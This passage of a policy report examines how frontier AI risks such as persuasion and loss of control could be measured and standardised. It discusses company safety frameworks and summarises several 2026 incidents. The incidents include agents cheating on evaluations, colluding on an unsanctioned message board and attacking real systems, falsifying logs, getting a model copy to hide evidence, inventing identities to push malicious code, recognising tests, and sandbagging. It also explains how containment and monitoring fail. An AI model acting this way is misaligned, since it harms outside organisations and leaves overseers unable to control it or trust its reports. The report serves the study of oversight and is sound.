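Exposure probably matters even more. If 2% of the city's voters talk to the chatbot and it moves each of them by 12.9 points, average opinion moves by about a quarter of a point. If half of them talk to it, average opinion moves by more than six. Replacing a champion debater with a model makes each conversation only about one and a half times as effective. The researchers paid people to talk for 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters. But a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once, which no team of canvassers can do.

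Participants also heard from only one persuader at a time. In a real campaign, the tram's supporters might also have a chatbot, and the effects of the two could largely cancel out. Researchers could measure this by having each participant talk to both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if the effects do cancel out, power might shift to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

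The laboratory figure isn't necessarily an upper limit. People may talk to the same chatbot every day for a year, and nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate. The experiments also provide little evidence about some of the people who matter most. All of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were adult volunteers, and Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups to future work. The Code's definition includes high-stakes decision-makers, but researchers can't recruit people such as ministers in large enough numbers for experiments like these.

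### Scenarios for the Code

Signatories have to write risk scenarios for manipulation, as they do for the other three risks the Code specifies. In March 2026, seven months after the Act's duties began to apply, the Taskforce of signatories was still discussing how to do this. CADE's *GPAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered influence through chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content.

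Sorting scenarios by the context in which people are exposed would be useful because each context needs a different test. Suppose Alder's scenario is about long chatbot conversations and Birch's is about large numbers of short posts on social media. Alder can copy Hackenburg and colleagues' design. Birch would learn little from that design, and needs to know how many people would see the posts and whether they would read them. For an application such as an AI companion, the company that trained the model may not know what instructions the application's maker has given the model. Akbulut and colleagues tested neither companionship nor the use of models to write material for influence campaigns, so companies have less to copy in these two contexts.

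If both companies had to cover all three contexts, their assessments would be easier to compare. But the context doesn't determine whether influence is manipulative, since the same chatbot can tell the truth about a tram's cost and lie about a hospital. CADE reported in March that the Taskforce would refine the methods further, but didn't mention them in its account of the July meeting.

### Opposite choices by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

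In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Its recent models had reached "medium" risk in this category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

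The framework's criteria help explain this choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The Future of Life Institute notes that "severe" means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a stolen election might not meet that definition. OpenAI's approach also has a good practical argument behind it, because an influence campaign depends on what people do with a model after release, which investigators, unlike a laboratory, can observe.

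*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but objects that OpenAI no longer lists persuasion even as a subject for research. This is the stronger criticism, because a company that stops measuring the capability may not notice when it rises from "medium" to "high", even if the company can reasonably doubt that persuasion belongs in the same category as biological weapons.

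In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind included a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company relied on "early research" to identify the areas most likely to lead to severe harm if unmitigated, and that it described no formal method for choosing them. Anthropic took a position closer to OpenAI's in its May 2025 policy, describing persuasion as "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

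The contrast has since narrowed. OpenAI now lists harmful manipulation among the key risk categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how it follows the Code, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The Code could bring the subject back into risk frameworks, but it doesn't specify how much influence is too much.

### A test method without a threshold

There is a good case that the methods for measuring persuasion are ready for a standard. Social scientists have long used randomised experiments to study how people change their minds. Testers can recruit thousands of adults online, and nobody has to handle anything dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the results of their three opinion experiments. Stronger models won't make these tests obsolete, as they do practice networks, because the measurement depends on people, who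 change much more slowly than models do.

A test-method standard could require random assignment, a preregistered analysis plan, a specified control group and a follow-up after a fixed number of months. It could also require companies to publish the model's instructions and the share of its claims that were false. Full transcripts would have to stay confidential, since someone could use them with the results to train a more persuasive model. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't share such transcripts, partly for this reason.

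The evidence lacks a comparison between laboratories. Hackenburg's and Akbulut's groups used different designs, so their work can't show whether two evaluators would get the same result for the same model. Testing this would be quick compared with an eight-week biology trial. Even with that comparison, an accurate title for the standard would refer to persuasion in conversation rather than harmful manipulation.

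A threshold is much further away. If regulators limited persuasiveness to that of the best human debaters, frontier models would already exceed the limit on average, and so would a chatbot that is very good at persuading patients to take their medicine. A developer could get under the limit by making the model write short, slow messages, but most users would hate it. A limit on false claims would be easier to defend, and Hackenburg and colleagues have already used software to check claims on a large scale. But it would miss a chatbot that, without saying anything false, frightens a voter who lives alone.

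## Measuring loss of control

Loss of control, the fourth risk that the Code specifies, occurs when a model does something its developer would have forbidden and the developer either doesn't notice or can't stop it. Unlike biological attacks, hacking and influence campaigns, it doesn't require someone who wants to use the model to cause harm.

Suppose a company uses a model to manage its servers at night. The model could start copies of itself on machines that nobody checks, and the copies could keep running after the company thinks it has shut the model down. To estimate this risk, an evaluator has to know whether the model can do this and whether it tends to do such things without being asked. Tests for ability are much more developed than tests for tendency.

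The same model can be safer in one company than in another, because the risk also depends on how the company monitors it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The report assessed companies rather than individual models, whereas Article 55 attaches its duties to models. A standard that covered only the model would leave out the company's monitoring.

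### How long a task a model can complete

Evaluators treat the ability to complete long tasks as rough evidence of whether a model could act on its own, because a model that loses track of its work after ten minutes can't run a secret operation for a week. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI's measure for cyber tasks is similar but uses an 80% success rate. Models usually finish much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

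METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

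where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half. If *b* is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. If *b* is 0.5, it manages that only on tasks of half an hour. Two models with the same horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

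In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. By May 2026 the best models had become so capable that METR warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's next update, was published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

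Judgement tasks are closer to what an agent would face if it worked for weeks without help, but people have to score them. METR therefore loses the automatic scoring that made the original measure attractive for a standard.

Time horizons also measure difficulty unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier for models than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold set at "ten times the previous model" would require more improvement at some points on the scale than at others.

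Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what models do in practice. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and models manage much shorter tasks. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. In a loss-of-control assessment, this error at least tends to overstate the risk rather than understate it, since hiding from a company's security staff would presumably be messy work too.

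### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. METR's definition of cheating is close to AISI's. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
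|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The second interval extends beyond five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the smallest and largest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

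The estimated time horizon depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a model attempts a twenty-hour task ten times. It solves the task three times without cheating, cheats five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first figure suggests a horizon below twenty hours, and the other two suggest one above it.

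METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It may well be right, but another laboratory could not have derived the same conclusion from the time horizon.

### What a test method would have to fix

If Alder and Birch tested Sol, Alder could report 11 hours and Birch 71 without either departing from the Code. For both to get one number, a test-method standard would have to settle at least the following:

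- **Tasks.** When METR (2026) changed its task suite and test software in January, the estimates for 14 models shifted somewhat, though mostly within the earlier margins of error.
- **Human times.** METR's testers come to each task with little background, so they probably take longer than an expert who knows the project. For some tasks METR relies on estimates.
- **Harness and budget.** METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks. A standard would need a rule for that choice, along with the limits on tokens and attempts that cyber tests also need.
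- **Cheating.** The standard would need a definition, a way to look for violations and a scoring rule. It would also need fixed wording for the instructions, since METR thinks the wording affects how often a model cheats.
- **Reporting.** The standard would have to specify the success rate and the curve, and a length above which a laboratory may only report "longer than this".

A committee could write all of this down within a year or two, and laboratories would probably then get more similar results, but they might still be measuring the wrong quantity. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring software skill, because a programmer who steals the answer hasn't shown that he can write the program. But an agent that breaks out of its instructions and deceives the scoring software has shown some of the skills it would need to escape a developer's control. Counting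 those attempts as failures could make a model look safer because it is good at getting around restrictions.

One remedy would be to report the three figures together with the rate of cheating. A standard could require that now, but it couldn't set a threshold for the result because nobody has yet worked out which figure predicts loss of control.

### When a model recognises the test

To measure a model's tendency to misbehave, evaluators put it in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. They might leave it a file it has no permission to read, or give it a goal it can reach faster by lying. The count is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

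Evaluation awareness undermines the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, because a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the model's behaviour during tests, but it can't show how the model behaves outside them.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that models' awareness of being tested affects results. They had trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding information or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made a model more convinced that it was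 being tested, and more common when they made it less convinced. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

Newer models haven't made loss of control easier to measure. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because that suggests OpenAI would catch worse ones. But METR said it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

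METR's argument is a serious obstacle to any pass mark for tendency. A lower rate of deception on a behavioural test could mean that the model deceives less or that it deceives better, and there is no way to tell which from the test alone.

Evaluators can use the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI avoids penalising models for what they write there, to reduce the chance that they learn to hide their intentions. A standard could require every developer to do the same. However, there may be too much text for people to read enough of it. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

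### Tests that reached real systems

Three sets of incidents in 2026 provided evidence that no laboratory had planned to collect. The fullest account is of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

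OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents separately on a cyber benchmark. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 ended up on a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. Most were looking for information about how the scoring software worked. They already had answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly assumed in their reasoning that the software would check how they had obtained them.

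The agents' reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person, but such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found no attempt by the agents to alert a human. They don't know how the behaviour arose in training, which they did not investigate, although a researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

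More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. A test of a single agent could have missed this, because much of what the agents did depended on what others had already found and asked them to do.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a quite different cause at Anthropic. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed.

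The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees a possible improvement in newer models but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

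Mythos 5 did harm because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Training models to treat suspicious situations as real might reduce both problems, but evaluators would need a way to check that a model does so consistently.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in the same month, during a cyber test for which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and it can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

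Nine of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, or about 21% of the 43 runs with that model. Anthropic's review found problems in about 0.004% of runs across its models. Neither figure measures how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general, because the two count somewhat different things and AISI's agents sometimes built on what earlier agents had left behind. Still, a difference this large suggests that the tendency to misbehave depends heavily on the set-up. AISI's task was hard, and faulty instructions sometimes made it look unsolvable by permitted means.

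Ruling out rare behaviour also takes many test runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent runs with no incidents. Even then, the result would hold only for the tasks and instructions used in those runs.

### Containment as a subject for standards

The incidents provide better evidence about how to contain tests than about what models tend to do. In each case it is fairly clear how the agents got out, and what might have stopped them or limited the damage:

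| Incident | How agents reached real systems | Controls that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | They exploited a previously unknown flaw in an isolated environment | Live monitoring, including of contact between agents |
| Anthropic, from April | A configuration error left the internet open | Checking the isolation before the test |
| AISI, July | AISI had allowed internet access | Access only to the sites the task needs, and live monitoring |

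Some organisations have already written down some rules for isolating agents during tests. METR's *Isolation Levels* defines a "strict" level, at which an agent can reach only what the test explicitly allows, and a "standard" level, at which the agent's access depends on the task. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and CAISI adopt its open-source tools for isolating agents.

Tools like these work only if evaluators choose the right settings. AISI's agents never had to break out of its isolated environment, because AISI had given them a way to reach the internet. METR's software defaults to the looser "standard" isolation level, although METR reserves that level for tasks that can't run under the strict one, which probably include the most realistic tests. A useful harmonised standard would have to specify when an evaluator may relax the isolation and who must approve it.

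A standard could also require evaluators to confirm that tasks are solvable, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor tests live with the power to stop them. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Such instructions are easy to add, but they can't replace technical barriers, because the agents at OpenAI carried out an attack they had identified as out of scope.

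Containment does fairly well on the five questions a standard has to answer. Evaluators can agree on what an unauthorised connection is, and such connections have already affected real organisations. Different testers can check the same network and get the same result, and few people would argue for a threshold other than zero. How long the controls stay adequate is less certain. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system its agents had been misusing, and it restarted tests the next day. Some of the new agents found another way to communicate in less than 24 hours.

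### Whether to wait for a valid test

The argument for waiting to standardise is strong for tests of a model's tendencies. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. If a harmonised standard included a behavioural test, a company would get a presumption of conformity even if its model passed only because it recognised the test.

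Supporters of early minimum requirements can accept all of this, because access controls can stop a model whatever its reason for trying to get past them. AISI now recommends designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. Testers can follow that advice without measuring the model's tendency to exceed its limits, and waiting for a valid measurement would leave outside organisations exposed.

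*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Tighter containment can also make a test less realistic and perhaps easier for the agent to recognise, which worsens the measurement problem. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against its risks. This trade-off is a reason to avoid a single rule for all tests, but it is hardly a reason to skip checking that internet access is off when testers believe it is.

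The case for minimum requirements on containment is therefore the stronger one, as long as the presumption of conformity covers only containment, not the model's behaviour. Such a standard would mainly support the Act's duties on security and mitigation. It would not specify how a company should evaluate loss of control.

The same standard could help researchers learn more from the next incident. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and search the training data, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had falsified. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the material, although it had taken part in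 the attack, and they caught it making errors. A rule requiring developers to preserve the model and keep a record that agents can't alter would not depend on agreement about how to measure tendency.

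## Company safety frameworks: thresholds, acceptable risk and safeguards

Developers have to decide whether to train and release a model even when the tests are inconclusive. To guide these decisions, several of the largest developers have written safety frameworks, policies that contain thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's "Critical". Standards committees often begin by writing down what an industry already does. They could do that here if the frameworks agreed, but so far they agree much more on form than content.

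### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

It should be fairly easy to find agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, because developers have copied from one another's frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires reports on capabilities and safeguards that parallel Anthropic's, and its criteria for choosing risks draw partly on Meta's framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds in advance, test their models and call for stronger protection above each threshold. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

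| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI self-improvement |
| Lower weapons threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons and deploy them | The model gives such people meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
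| Higher weapons threshold | The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Company's plan at the higher threshold | Extend at least the existing protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
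| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower weapons thresholds are similar enough that a committee could probably merge them, but their plans for the higher threshold differ too much. If both companies had a model that could design a new pathogen, OpenAI's policy would require the company to stop until it had worked out what protection was adequate, whereas Anthropic could continue with an extended version of its existing protection.

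Neither policy has thresholds for all four risks that the Code specifies. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyber attacks, and OpenAI has none for manipulation, a risk that Google DeepMind added to its framework in 2025. Both companies deal with legal requirements in separate documents, though OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its legal compliance document.

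Anthropic and OpenAI can set different thresholds for the same danger. Both worry that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can no longer oversee it. Anthropic would act if the pace of progress doubled, automation was a plausible cause, and the trend pointed to further acceleration. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Each company also has a second criterion, based on whether AI can do the researchers' work. But on speed alone, a threefold acceleration could meet Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's. Neither company derives its number from an estimate of the harm.

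### Nine versions in less than three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. That whole period is shorter than the time the EU took to get from requesting AI standards to the first citation. OpenAI has revised its framework less often, replacing its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with version 2 in April 2025. Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 of its framework by September 2025.

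The number of updates exaggerates the instability, because one of Anthropic's did little more than amend a footnote. A larger change in October 2024 matters more, because it replaced two numerical rules with general requirements. Anthropic's first version had required evaluators to use 1% of a model's computing power on elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level. The company explained that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict the right buffer. Anthropic (2026), a log of policy updates, also records that evaluations in one domain were never designed to establish the buffer, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.

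A test-method standard would need rules like those two. If a committee had adopted them for a standard in 2023, the company that invented them would have abandoned them within thirteen months, long before the standard came out.

Anthropic has also had trouble defining its threshold for automated research, which it acknowledges "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2026 it had to clarify that the threshold refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, not of researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the overall improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly accelerated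 research but something else slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contained no safeguards standard for models at the Critical level, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it found that Astra might be Critical for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. The company put its largest planned training run on hold and kept many Astra workloads paused, while others continued under new security requirements. It also concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. By 3 September it had released Astra with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

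The framework made OpenAI slow down, which is an achievement for a voluntary policy. But the company seems to have worked out much of what "Critical" requires while it was already developing a Critical model. A standard copied from the 2025 text would have required developers to stop without specifying when they could safely resume.

### Going ahead because competitors will

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

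On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite that dropped this unconditional commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do frontier research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had stopped.

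Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show it has contained catastrophic risk. Both commitments apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, so helping people build novel weapons would not by itself trigger either one. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. It may still pause in other cases, and would "strongly consider" doing so.

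OpenAI's framework includes a clause on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other models. If a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a risk report on their own.

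Such clauses have some merit. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, strict limits on another company's model may inconvenience honest users without slowing an attacker much.

Small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 10%. Each can call its own contribution modest, but after the tenth release the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its starting level. OpenAI's second condition would prevent this if a 10% increase counted as meaningful, but OpenAI does not specify how large a meaningful increase is. A developer also has to judge its competitors' safeguards from outside, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to do so.

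A marginal-risk clause would do more harm in a harmonised standard than in a company policy, because the least careful developer could lower the requirements for every developer that holds a presumption of conformity. Article 55 makes no exception for what competitors do, though the Taskforce of signatories discussed such clauses in July 2026. A regulator could at least set one baseline for all companies, so that no company had to estimate its competitors' risk.

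### Why thresholds describe capabilities

Established safety standards define risk differently from company thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in standards. That definition combines the probability of harm to people with its severity. A threshold such as whether a model could "significantly help" people make a weapon specifies neither. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives examples, but sets no fixed limit. OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm, but not on the probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

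A calculation with invented numbers shows why companies avoid stating a probability. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how many deaths its model will cause each year by helping people carry out biological attacks, but can give only a range for each input.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt an attack in a year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards | 1% | 10% |
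| Percentage points the model adds to that group's chance of success | 0.1 | 10 |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 100 | 10,000 |

Multiplying the low values gives 0.001 deaths a year, and multiplying the high values gives 1,000. The estimates differ by a factor of a million, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 100.

The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. This calculation instead assumes that they are independent and that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with the uncertainty following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The four ranges extend 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 powers of ten on either side of their midpoints, so the 90% range for their product extends √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.6 powers of ten, on either side. The middle estimate is 1 death a year, with a 90% range from about 0.03 to 38.

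The average is about 12 deaths a year, because a few very bad combinations raise it. Under a rule that allowed at most five deaths a year, the model would therefore pass if judged by the middle estimate but fail if judged by the average.

Even with better testing, the estimate of deaths would remain very uncertain. If an excellent uplift trial narrowed the third input to a factor of two, the 90% range for deaths would still span a factor of about 290. The developer can't run an experiment to find out how many groups will attempt an attack.

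Companies can therefore reasonably base thresholds on capability, the input they can test most directly before release. But somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a capability threshold leaves that decision unstated. The threshold also stays the same when the risk changes, for instance because more groups want to attack or hospitals are better prepared. Standards drafters who adopted a company's threshold would also adopt its implicit assumptions about attackers, victims and acceptable losses.

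### Unsolved problems at every stage

Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, following the structure of ISO 31000, the general international standard on the subject. They sort the problems they found into three kinds:

- Scientists or engineers haven't reached a consensus.
- Frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or challenges it.
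- People agree on what to do but don't do it properly.

The distinction is useful because a standards committee can settle some conflicts of terminology and procedure, and a regulator can require companies to follow agreed practice, but neither can fill gaps in the science. Ziosi and colleagues propose no solutions. They warn that a stage with few listed problems isn't necessarily more mature, since researchers may understand it too poorly to say what is wrong.

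Unlike company frameworks, existing standards provide a clear sequence of steps and defined terms, but they were written mostly with narrow AI systems in mind. A 2025 comparison of frontier AI practice with mature standards in healthcare and other sectors, also led by Ziosi, identified gaps in both standards and guidance.

In the next table, the planning example comes from the Oxford-led review. The others come from the companies' frameworks and the calculation above.

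| Stage | An open problem |
|---|---|
| Planning: set the scope, goals and criteria | How to list the foreseeable misuses of a model that has no single purpose |
| Identification: find sources of risk and possible events | Whether manipulation belongs among the severe risks |
| Analysis: estimate likelihood and consequences | How to estimate the number and skill of attackers |
| Evaluation: decide whether the risk is acceptable | Whether a competitor's behaviour can make a risk acceptable |
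| Mitigation: reduce the risk until it is acceptable | How much evidence shows that safeguards are sufficient |

The planning problem seems partly scientific and partly due to poor practice. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature because a model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the products that other companies build on it. But Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, which they could start doing now.

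The use of marginal risk looks more like a conflict with established practice. In the process Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria before comparing the risk with them. A company that relaxes its criteria after seeing a competitor's release reverses this order, even if it has a good reason.

### Whether the safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a malicious user can't cause severe harm with a model: the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, monitoring catches the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or only trustworthy people have access. The company chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level the safeguard has to reach. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

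AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because "sufficiently" is as vague in the framework as "appropriate" is in the Code.

Developers combine safeguards, so measuring each one separately isn't enough. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid repair when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 attacks get through all four (0.1^4). If every layer misses the same attacks, because the same disguise fools them all, 1 in 10 get through. Tests of the individual layers would give identical results in both cases, so a test-method standard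 would have to require attacks on the complete system.

Some properties of safeguards, such as response time, are easier to measure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A standard could specify response times like these, and an auditor could check them with staged incidents. But response times don't measure how much suspicious activity the monitoring system misses.

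It is also unclear how long a successful test remains good evidence, since some of OpenAI's agents got around its new controls within a day in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more demanding routine, in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape their isolated environments, reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be kept apart from. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

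Using new models as attackers keeps the test from becoming too easy, which a fixed list of attacks can't do. But the models might underperform on a safety test, a problem called sandbagging that OpenAI's own framework lists as a subject for further research. If the attacking models don't find a way out, the isolation may be good or the models may have underperformed.

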